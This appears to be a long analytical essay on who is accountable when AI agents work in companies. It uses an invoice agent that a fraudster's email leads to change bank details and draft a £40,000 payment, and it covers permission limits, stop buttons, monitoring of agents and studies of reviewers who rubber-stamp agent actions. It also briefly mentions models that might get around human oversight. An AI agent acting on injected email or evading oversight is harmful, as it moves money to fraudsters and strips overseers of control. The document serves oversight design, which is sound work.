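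Instructions work only if the model follows them, so the designer backs them up with access permissions:

| System | What the agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice inbox | Read messages and attachments | Send messages outside the company |
| Orders and deliveries | Read the records | Change them |
| Supplier records | Read the approved bank details | Add or change bank details |
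| Payment system | Create a draft payment | Release a payment |

IMDA makes a similar distinction between structural or rule-based controls and those that exist only in the prompt. A properly set up payment system will not release money for an agent that lacks permission, whatever the model outputs. The agent also has its own login instead of using the clerk's, so the log shows which of them did what, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the clerk.

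When a supplier changes banks, a colleague in purchasing calls the supplier on the number already on file and updates the record. This is slower than letting the agent do it, so honest suppliers will sometimes wait a few extra days to be paid.

IMDA recommends checkpoints where a human approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. Requiring approval for every action would bring back the two hundred approvals a day. Suppose that 170 of the day's payments are under £1,000, match their orders and go to accounts that haven't changed in a year. The clerk checks a random 20 of these, at three minutes each, and approves the rest as a batch. That takes an hour of the seven-hour day and leaves 12 minutes for each of the other 30 payments. Errors in the batch can still get through, but each would cost less than £1,000, and the company could ask a supplier it knows to return the money.

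For the 30, the approval screen shows the invoice beside the order, the age of the bank account and who last changed it. "Hold" is as easy to click as "approve". If the clerk had seen "account added today" next to £40,000, they might not have approved the payment.

The agent also needs rules for when to escalate and to whom. The experts at Yurrita and colleagues' workshop thought that an agent should consult a person when its output is very uncertain, and one gave the example of checking with the user if it's unclear whether a food is gluten-free. A model can be confidently wrong, though, so the designer adds triggers that don't depend on its confidence:

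- If the amount differs from the order by more than 2%, or the same invoice number appears twice, the case goes to the clerk.
- If the bank details on an invoice differ from the approved ones, the case goes to purchasing.
- If a message asks for secrecy or unusual speed, the case goes to the financial controller.

If nobody replies, the payment stays on hold. Without that rule, the agent might treat silence as consent in order to meet the due date.

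Each of these people needs a named backup who has the same access and has practised the task. Otherwise, when the clerk is ill, the invoices pile up or a colleague who has never seen the screen approves them to clear the queue. The designer needs a backup too, because if only one person knows how to reconfigure an agent, nobody will know how once that person leaves.

Then the company releases the agent gradually. The agent first runs on last quarter's invoices with no connection to the payment system. After that, it prepares real drafts, and the clerk checks every one. Batch approval comes last, and only for types of invoice that the agent has handled well.

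The designer has to decide in advance what counts as doing the job well, and a run of successes can be weaker evidence than it looks. After 500 correct invoices in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At 200 invoices a day, that is roughly one error a day. Fraud is harder to test for because it is rare. If one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, the chance of seeing none in ten working days is more than one in three, so a perfect record over that period would not show that the agent can detect fraud. The designer therefore plants fake invoices in the trial, including one with new bank details and a plausible covering email, and repeats the tests whenever the model, the instructions or a connected system changes.

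Finally, the designer writes a stop procedure. The clerk, the backup and the controller can each press a button that disables the agent's login, which is more dependable than messaging the agent to stop. The button also freezes every draft the agent has prepared. The procedure names the person who decides when to restart the agent and explains how staff will process urgent invoices by hand until then. The company rehearses the procedure twice a year, partly because a clerk who has never pressed the button may hesitate to press it on a mere suspicion.

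If the fraudster's email arrived now, the agent would find that the account number didn't match the approved record. It couldn't change the record, so it would hold the invoice and alert purchasing, who would ring the real supplier. If the agent ignored its instructions and drafted the payment anyway, the clerk would see the new account on the screen. The fraud could still succeed if purchasing skipped the phone call, and configured limits can fail in other ways, but this attack would now face more checks than a single hurried clerk.

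### A course for the people who set up teams

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, teaches some of this work to team leads in *Building Effective Human Agent Teams*, a 45-minute course of five lessons that requires no technical background. The course builds on a June 2026 post, *Building effective human-agent teams*, about how Anthropic's own teams use agents. It has four principles: clear roles, a written goal (or "north star"), access to the right information, and autonomy that grows as the agent proves reliable.

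Much of this matches the invoice agent's configuration. In Anthropic's lesson *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?*, a shared agent has its own identity and credentials, so the team can decide what it may reach. In a separate Anthropic exercise, learners list who leads each job and how its results get checked. They keep decisions that need judgment with people, and mark one job they wouldn't hand to an agent yet. Anthropic's *Practical ways to get started* recommends giving every recurring job one owner and starting with a single visible task, such as a morning briefing that a person reviews for the first few days.

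The post also reports that some people at Anthropic limit how much work agents do in a day to keep the number of items needing human review manageable. A designer could do the same for the clerk by capping the number of payments the agent prepares.

The advice on access is quite different from what the invoice agent needs. Anthropic's teams set a few broad security boundaries around whole workspaces and let information flow freely to the people and agents inside them. The reasoning is that agents can only use what they can find, and that deciding on access one document at a time confuses everyone. The first point applies to the invoice agent, which will flag a correct invoice as an error if it can't see the message in which purchasing agreed to a price rise. But the case for broad access is much stronger for reading than for writing. The agent could read everything in the finance workspace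 and still have no power to change a bank account. Broad reading also carries a risk, since an agent that can see salaries could leak them.

Anthropic's *Organizational checklist* has five questions for deciding whether a team is ready, covering open information, written ownership, the right tools, a way to check the agent's work before a person sees it, and a shared goal. The original invoice team could have passed. Its information was searchable, the clerk owned approvals, and the agent had every tool it needed, including the one for editing supplier records. A second agent could have checked each invoice against the supplier's record, but the first agent had already changed that record. The team's goal was to pay suppliers on time. None of the questions covers what the agent must never do or how to stop it.

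This may be partly because many of Anthropic's examples come from software development. Its engineers have sent agents to fix 500 bugs independently, after first supervising them more closely. Code comes with automatic tests, and a team can often reverse a bad change, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be gone within the hour. Anthropic also sells the agents that the course prepares teams to use, and it offers its own experience as evidence without comparing teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

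The course and the guidelines also differ over who should configure the agent. Yurrita and colleagues assigned customisation to the designer, but Anthropic encourages teams to do it themselves and suggests that they turn anything they have explained twice into written instructions for the agent. That seems fine for a morning briefing, because somebody can rewrite the briefing if an instruction is bad. For payments, the team could propose instructions and the designer could test them before they take effect.

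### When "team designer" is nobody's job

One objection to this view is that many companies have no team designer. One expert who tested the guidelines pointed out that real organisations are more complicated than the four roles suggest: "we have procurement, we have innovation teams, we have unions."

The original invoice agent could easily have resulted from a series of reasonable decisions. Procurement might have bought a product that could edit supplier records because more features looked like better value. An engineer might then have connected it to the invoice inbox, as requested. The clerk's line manager, who understood that the agent "handled the matching", might have told the clerk to approve what it prepared. Together, these decisions would have given an agent that read strangers' emails the power to redirect the company's money, without anyone having decided that it should have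 that power.

A supporter of the control view can reply that each duty belongs to whoever makes the relevant decision, whatever their job title. Procurement controls the purchase, so it should find out which functions the company can switch off. It also controls the contract. According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS's summary of the first version of IMDA's framework, organisations should clarify how they divide risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers. The engineer controls the connections and should grant the narrowest access that works, then tell the line manager in plain words what the agent can still do. The line manager controls the clerk's tasks and should speak up if nobody could do the checks properly in the time available.

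This reply covers the separate decisions but not their combination. Reading outside email is harmless enough on its own, and so is updating supplier records from a trusted form. The danger came from combining them, and none of the three people could see both. Someone therefore has to review the whole configuration before launch and be able to refuse it. That reviewer would be a named person, as in the first view, but the company would choose them for their ability to change the design. The head of finance would qualify only if the engineers had to act on the head's objections.

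Some software managers can plausibly design their teams alone. An engineering leader whose team has agents that write code and sort support tickets writes in LeadDev that designing such teams is "a key requirement" of the job. That leader presumably understands both the work and the tools. A finance manager is less likely to understand both, and would need an engineer's help to judge what a permission allows.

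Team members can also have some control over the design. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), by a group that includes the agent's core developers, describes an agent that more than 20 teams at one large technology company used over five months. The teams could give it the same access as a human colleague and list the people it could message unprompted. Individual members could refine its access to files as they would for a colleague. An employee who shares a folder with such an agent makes a small design decision and, on this view, has a small duty to check what is in the folder. The developers have a larger duty, because they decided how sharing would work and could have added a warning for confidential files.

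Sometimes nobody has designed the team, because the company switched the agent on and kept every default setting, so the defaults became the design. The developer is responsible for choosing sensible defaults, but it can't know, for example, that one customer's clerk has only two minutes for each payment. Only the company could have appointed somebody to check whether the defaults suited its work, so under the control view the designer's duties fall to higher management. But an employee who sets up an agent without telling anyone takes on those duties, the first of which is not to lend the agent a login that can move money.

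A company can find the gaps before launch by listing every setting, from the written goal to the stop button, and naming the person who can change each one. If nobody can be named for the permission to edit supplier records, the agent shouldn't have it yet. The list will also include items that no designer controls. For example, a designer can cap the number of payments the agent prepares in a day, but can't hire a second clerk to check them.

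## The view that the organisation owes a safe system of work

Only higher management can hire a second clerk. It also sets the clerk's targets, pays for training and decides whether to automate payments. On the third view, these powers come with a duty to give staff a safe system of work. The phrase comes from British workplace-safety law, where it concerns how an employer organises, equips and supervises a job so that people can do it without getting hurt. Applied to AI agents, it would mean that a company can't rely on a clerk to catch an agent's errors unless it has given the clerk a realistic chance to do so.

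### Active failures and latent conditions

The argument comes from research on accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. The psychologist James Reason, who wrote *Human Error* (1990), distinguished active failures from what he later called latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or a broken rule by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a nurse, and its effects usually appear at once. A latent condition is a weakness that managers or designers created earlier, often without realising it. It can go unnoticed for years until something triggers it.

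Some latent conditions, such as understaffing, make mistakes more likely. Others weaken the defences that should catch mistakes, as when an alarm goes off so often that staff ignore it. In the £40,000 fraud, the clerk's approval was the active failure, while the clerk's workload and the uninformative approval request were latent conditions. Both conditions existed before the fraudster wrote the email, and a replacement clerk would face them too.

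Latent conditions are also easier to find in advance than individual mistakes. Nobody can predict which invoice a tired clerk will approve without checking properly, but a manager can work out in a few seconds that the clerk has too little time for each one.

A problem with the theory is that every organisation has latent conditions, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will nearly always find some. Finding one doesn't prove that it caused the loss, because many understaffed offices never lose £40,000. The theory is also little help to a manager choosing which of fifty weaknesses to fix first. A fair version of the duty would cover only weaknesses that management knew about or could have found with reasonable effort.

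### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez's phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

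The NTSB also looked at what Uber had done before that night. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to allow for people walking across the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The previous autumn, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could review video of its operators at work but rarely did, and it had no dedicated safety manager.

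In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed three contributing factors, Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

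The criminal case was much narrower. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family. The operator in the driver's seat was therefore the only one to face a criminal penalty, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

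Vasquez still bears some blame, since many people in the same seat would have put the phone away. But Uber asked one person to watch the road for hours while a machine drove, and should have expected some operators to stop paying attention. A second operator or regular checks of the video might have caught the problem before anyone died, and only Uber could have arranged either.

### What management has to do

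Management's first duty is to decide whether to use an agent at all. Before Dayos launched its IT support agent, it scored each type of ticket on three questions, which IMDA reproduces: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. A company can most easily skip the third question, but if nobody has time to review the work, it shouldn't count review as a safeguard. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller companies, goes further and rules out starting with some jobs, including hiring decisions, legal commitments and high-value payments that an agent makes alone.

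Then management has to pay for the oversight it has promised. In the redesigned invoice process, the clerk spends an hour on a sample of small payments and six hours on the 30 larger ones. Suppose the agent works so well that the company takes on more business and daily invoices rise from 200 to 300. If the proportions stayed the same, 45 would need a full check, which would take nine hours. The company can hire someone or accept slower payments. If it does neither, the clerk will check less, whatever the policy requires. The business case for the agent should include these extra hours, which may cancel some of the savings.

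Written policies do less than managers tend to hope. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which depends more on conventions that groups work out among themselves. A rule that clerks must open every invoice can coexist for years with a convention of opening only those that look odd. Managers have to watch the work to find out which one their staff follow.

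One purpose of an audit is to check whether reviewers are actually examining an agent's actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change those actions and how long they take, because a very low rejection rate or very quick reviews may mean that people are approving without looking. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is good, so an auditor would have to recheck some approved actions to tell the difference. And if managers punish quick reviews, clerks who approve invoices will learn to leave each one open longer before approving it. These measures are better used to find where reviewers have too much work than to grade individual reviewers.

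The same problem affects incident reports. Suppose the clerk approves a payment, notices the strange account a minute later and cancels the payment. The company needs to hear about this, because the next clerk may not notice in time. But reporting it means admitting a mistake, and a clerk who expects a disciplinary warning will probably keep quiet. Management therefore has to promise not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report.

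This promise needn't cover everything. Reason recommended asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that situation. Most clerks with two minutes per invoice would sometimes approve one unread, so punishing this clerk would achieve little. A clerk who approved a friend's fake invoices would fail the test.

Management also has to keep the power to stop an agent. Besides an off switch, this requires that staff know nobody will blame them for a false alarm, and that the company can carry on without the agent. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over routine work, and its updated framework connects this loss to business continuity. If nobody in the finance office remembers how to match invoices by hand, the controller will hesitate to switch the agent off on a busy day, even with good reason.

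### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework for agents sets out many of these duties in more detail than most official guidance. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

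The framework covers four areas:

- Assess and limit the risks before launch. The organisation picks suitable tasks, gives each agent the least access it needs, and ties the agent's identity to a person or department.
- Make people meaningfully accountable. It divides up the duties inside and outside the company, decides which actions need approval, and checks that the approvals still work.
- Use technical controls and processes. It tests agents before launch, releases them gradually and monitors them afterwards.
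- Enable users to act responsibly. It tells them what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and trains those who use it in their own work.

Even the fourth area, which is about users, consists mostly of things the organisation must do for them. IMDA also offers an illustration of how to divide duties inside a company. The last column here applies it to the invoice agent:

| Who | Duties in IMDA's illustration | For the invoice agent |
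|---|---|---|
| Leaders, such as board members and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data, and the process for escalating problems | Decide whether an agent may prepare payments |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Remove its permission to edit bank details |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic protections and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses | Email it a fake invoice |
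| Users | Use it responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report problems promptly | Report an account that looks wrong |

This illustrative table omits two of management's duties. The leaders' list doesn't mention staffing or time for review, although IMDA warns elsewhere that constant approvals tire people out. A company could therefore assign every duty on the list and still leave the clerk with two hundred approvals a day. The table also requires users to report problems promptly, but it doesn't require anyone to protect them when they do.

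IMDA published an update on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The January version had advised organisations to audit human oversight regularly, and the update added rejection rates and review times as measures. It also advised companies to block an agent's action by default if the human supervisor cannot be reached. New passages cover the uncontrolled spread of agents within a company and how a small change to one agent can disrupt others that depend on it.

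The update also adds requirements for suppliers. In January, IMDA wanted contracts to cover security, performance guarantees and data protection, and products to have features such as separate credentials for each agent and logs of the tools it has used. By May, it was also warning that outside agents can be hard to observe, and telling organisations to require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. If a supplier can't meet these requirements, the organisation should look elsewhere, build its own agent, or give the supplier's agent less to do. A large bank can probably insist on most of this, but a small firm that accepts standard terms online can't, and may only be able to limit what the agent does.

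### What the case studies add

The update came with more than ten case studies, and several show management making choices that no clerk or engineer could make alone. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by how much freedom they have. Those with the least freedom go through a quick process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those with the most need a review by the people responsible for the company's overall IT design. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with outside software to that software. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly within its own product, but probably not with everything else MSD uses.

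GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds digital government services, released its coding assistants in phases. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the first phase included only GovTech's own employees and low-risk systems, with no external tools. During this phase, the agency built central logging and monitoring, tested the assistants against attacks and reduced the mental load on the people approving their actions. That load is easy to neglect, because an approval process that suits a small group may exhaust a whole department.

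The company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, before each run the human resources director issues the agent a digital authorisation that covers only that month. It specifies which employees' records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can pay out in total, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If everyone forgets about the agent, its authorisation runs out. The invoice company could do the same with a monthly spending limit, although a director who signs the same form every month may stop reading it.

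Tencent's engineers use a coding agent, CodeBuddy, that can read files freely but needs approval to change them. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a system command can be permanent for that project. The organisation or the individual user can loosen or tighten the default settings for each project, and the software prompts the user again if a previously approved command looks suspicious. This saves engineers many clicks, but one hurried approval can stay in force on a project for months, so the organisation has a reason to fix the settings on its riskiest projects itself.

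These examples show what companies do, but give little evidence of how well it works. The companies contributed the cases, and some of them sell the products involved. The studies of MSD, GovTech, Terminal 3 and Tencent do not compare incidents before and after the measures. They do show that large organisations can carry out such measures, which counters the complaint that the framework's requirements are impossible to meet.

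### How AI companies manage agents among their own staff

AI companies are both developers and employers, and their staff often use new models before anyone else. Anthropic limits how much agents do in a day so that people can keep up with the reviewing, which is the kind of management measure this view calls for. OpenAI has published more about approvals and stopping agents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release. A model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it, so the first review matters as much as the second. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, had already extended its assessment of severe risks to some models in internal use, out of concern that they might get around human oversight. OpenAI also isolates its research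 models technically to limit what they can reach.

Reviewers need written evidence to assess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain advanced training runs. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an organised argument about the risks, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. An ordinary company could write a simpler version, such as two pages on why it believes the invoice agent can't redirect money, with the test results attached.

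To carry out halt orders, OpenAI has built a central system that tracks the models running across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the decision to stop its job. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too. Likewise, the invoice agent's payments stay on hold if nobody answers.

Stopping the model may take less time than noticing the problem and deciding to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, from August, reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity. In 30 minutes, the invoice agent would prepare about 14 payments. The delay might not matter if a clerk still had to approve them,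 but an agent that could release money by itself would already have sent them.

OpenAI is describing its own arrangements, and Control Room covers its research systems, not an ordinary office. Most employers couldn't build anything like it, but they can still copy the decisions behind it, such as who may order a halt, who gets the alert, and what happens to the agents when the monitoring fails.

### What governance staff find hard

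The people who have to apply such rules across a large company say they have a more basic problem, which is that they don't know what agents their company has. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in governance. Companies had encouraged employees to build agents with tools that need little or no programming, and some ended up with thousands of agents without a matching increase in oversight. The researchers call this "agent sprawl".

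Inherited permissions make the sprawl dangerous, because an agent often runs with the access of the person who created it. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, explained that if an employee with access to patient records shares an agent they built with a colleague who has no such access, the colleague can reach the records through the agent. Neither needs to intend harm. IMDA's rule of thumb, that people shouldn't give an agent more access than they have themselves, wouldn't prevent this, because the creator was entitled to see the records. The company would also have to check the permissions of whoever is using the agent.

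Interviewees also worried about connections between agents. A company's agent may deal with a supplier's agent, which may connect to a fourth or fifth party that the company has never heard of. One interviewee asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Interviewees also feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to stop them, especially if the agents can change or delete data. Regulators argue that the organisation that puts an agent to work should be responsible, but practitioners said that such organisations struggle to oversee every agent and decision.

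Nearly all the interviewees wanted to begin with an inventory of agents and their owners. Elsayed and Jones propose adding a map of which agents depend on which, and a card for each agent listing its owner, connections, level of autonomy and evidence that it has only the access it needs. In the survey, 80% of executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. The paper also reports that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure leaves out those who chose "critical", so it doesn't show that executives care less about human oversight.

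Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products, and they didn't test whether inventories or cards reduce harm. Ten interviews also can't show how common these problems are. The healthcare example is still convincing because it follows directly from how the permissions work. It also supports the organisational view, since each employee can see only the agents they build or use. Only the company can compile the full list and require everyone to register new ones.

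### When one person holds every role

In a small firm, one person may fill all three roles. For example, the owner of a six-person company who sets up an invoice agent and then approves its payments is the team designer, the team member and the organisation's entire higher management.

This solves some problems. The owner knows that the agent reads strangers' emails and can edit bank details, a combination that nobody in the larger company could see. An owner who is short of time can slow the agent down without asking anyone. If the money disappears, the person blamed will be the one who had the power to prevent it.

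The firm loses a second opinion, because nobody but the owner reviews the setup before launch. If a misunderstanding leads the owner to configure the agent badly, it will probably also lead them to approve the result. In an audit, the owner would be checking their own work. There may also be nobody to stop the agent while the owner is on holiday.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of 14 controls for small and medium-sized companies, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. They also suggest a one-page charter for each agent that states its purpose, what it may and may not do, who owns it and how to shut it down. Their paper synthesises other work and presents no new field data, and they say the framework still needs testing. Fourteen controls may be realistic for a firm of 200 people.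 In a firm of six, the business owner and the technical owner will often be the same person, so the two roles will not be separate in practice.

A very small firm would do better to give agents jobs that need fewer controls. Koch and Wellbrock describe a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft but can't change anything in the firm's systems, and a "prepare-and-approve" agent, which waits for a person to confirm each action. Either suits an owner who can't watch the agent all day. The firm's accountant could also check a sample of payments every quarter, and many business bank accounts can require two people to approve a payment to a new account. Even someone who doesn't understand AI, such as the owner's spouse or office manager, can ask why a familiar supplier has changed banks.

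### A duty that belongs to all of management

Large companies have the opposite problem, because so many managers share the duty that each can leave it to the others. After the £40,000 fraud, the finance director might say that IT had assessed the agent, IT might say that finance decided how many clerks to employ, and human resources might say that nobody had asked for training. All three could be telling the truth, so concluding that "the organisation failed" would be accurate but would change nothing. Uber's lack of a dedicated safety manager shows how this can happen even when the danger is obvious.

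The usual reply is to name a senior executive, as the World Economic Forum recommends. The executive would answer for the conditions in which people work, not for every decision an agent makes. This avoids the difficulty with the named-owner view, which is that an executive can't know what is in each invoice or loan application. The executive would need only a few facts, all easy to check: how many approvals each clerk handles, whether the training took place, what the last audit found, and how long staff wait for an answer when they report a problem. With a budget, the executive could also change them.

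An executive who answers for safe working but earns a bonus for cutting the finance department's costs has a reason not to pay for the second clerk. An executive without a budget would, like the clerk, be blamed for staffing that someone else controls. The executive therefore needs the authority to stop an agent and direct access to the board.

Even then, other people will make some of the decisions. If the executive asks for a second clerk and the chief executive refuses, the minutes should record the request, the reason for refusing it and the chief executive's name. The chief executive is then responsible for going without the clerk. The refusal might be sensible, because a second clerk is worth the salary only if people who review an agent's work catch its mistakes.

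## Whether people who review agents' work catch the errors

People who review AI output miss many of its errors, and in some recent studies they missed most of them. This is a problem for any division of duties that relies on team members to catch errors. If a clerk tries to check every payment but still overlooks most of the wrong ones, making the clerk responsible for checking does little to protect the company. The designer would then have to make errors rarer or less harmful, and management would have to change how the clerk works or stop relying on the clerk as a safeguard.

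Companies rarely know how many errors their reviewers miss, because a missed error looks like correct work until somebody complains. Researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers notice.

### The organisation-chart experiment

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. All of them reviewed documents as part of their jobs. Of these managers, 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. An executive at a logistics company described an agent with a job description and performance targets as "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

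About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. Within each field, the documents differed only in their supposed author. The researchers told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used. They told others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart, or Alex, a human employee in the same position.

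Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought a tool had drafted the documents found 41% of the errors, and the figures for the other two labels were within half a percentage point of that. About 30% of the passages they flagged contained no error. Experienced managers therefore missed more than half of the errors, whether they thought a machine or a colleague had written the documents.

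The label did seem to matter to managers whose own organisations already had agents on the chart:

| Outcome in this subgroup | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 37% | about 30% | down 7 points |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | down 0.07, or 16% |
| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost | 50% | 72% | up 22 points, or 44% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | down 9 points |
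| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | up 8 points |

The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, so a manager can't score well by flagging everything. The share of errors found was lower than the F1 score, and the two are easy to confuse.

Nearly every manager wanted a second reviewer when asking for one carried no penalty, so the researchers attached prize tickets to a further request. Managers who asked for help gained tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had found more. Wiles doesn't think the managers who passed the work on were necessarily impressed by it, and Dunham reports that she described their attitude as "it's already not my job". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager at a company with an agent called Kevin, where people usually explain an error by saying "Kevin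 made a mistake".

These managers were often right to ask for a second reviewer, though, because so many of them had missed more than half of the errors. The "AI employee" label therefore made their requests match their actual performance more often. Their opinion of their own checking was less reliable. In the earlier survey, 66% of managers at organisations with agents on the chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other organisations.

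### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Wiles and colleagues don't report how many of the 813 managers worked in organisations with agents on the chart. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, there were about 190, or some 60 for each label, so the estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 8.4 points between organisations with and without agents on the chart, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. The evidence that accountability shifted more where agents were on the chart is weaker still, because the result is significant only at the 10% level.

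A researcher who splits a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with a striking result by chance. Wiles and colleagues had a reason to look at this group, since "AI employee" may sound like empty talk in a company that has none. They also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern. They registered their outcomes in advance, but don't state in their draft that they also registered this subgroup.

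The researchers randomised the label but not whether a manager's company had agents on its chart, so the experiment also can't show that adding an agent to the chart makes managers careless. Companies with agents on the chart tended to be larger, and their managers in the study were more often below director level. These managers may already have been inclined to respond to the label this way, in which case redrawing the chart wouldn't affect how they respond.

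Press reports differ on the size of the effect. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the research team, reports an 18% fall in errors found. The researchers' preliminary draft from March 2026 gives 16%, as does a July version, according to Dunham. The two figures probably measure different things. The 16% is the fall in the F1 score, whereas the share of errors found fell from 37% to about 30%, or by roughly 19%.

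Some reports make the larger mistake of leaving out the subgroup. BCG's summary gives the 18% as if it applied to managers in general. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) gives no percentage, but it also reports that managers found fewer errors in an AI employee's work without mentioning the subgroup. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, correctly reports that the label made little difference overall.

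Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent an accountable human owner and setting minimum standards for review, which fits the named-owner view. But their results suggest that clear ownership alone might achieve little. Even if it undid the whole effect of the label, managers in the subgroup would find 37% of the errors instead of 30%.

### When approval becomes routine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, especially after it has often been right. Linda Skitka and colleagues published an early demonstration of it in 1999, using a flight-simulation experiment. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while people who watched the instruments without an aid missed 3%.

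The organisation-chart experiment couldn't reveal much of this bias because the managers were new to ALEX-3 and had only 20 minutes with it. Unlike a clerk who has approved an agent's payments every day for months, they hadn't seen a long run of good work that could make them less careful.

Software developers have had the most practice at approving what agents do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone reveals little about how carefully they review, because most of the commands are safe. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39%. Some of them may prefer a different approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. At some point, 62% of users have stopped reviewing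 some or all commands, either by turning the permission requests off or by clicking "don't ask again" for the type of command that can do the most damage.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

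Real developers may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that should have made them more careful. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still approve more than half of them.

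Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how reviews of AI agents' work changed over months on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's proposed changes. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, 11,429 reviews in total, and divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. Reviewers approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth and 42% in the last, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from about 1.0 per review to 0.8. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during those months, so reviewers weren't simply getting more lenient with everyone.

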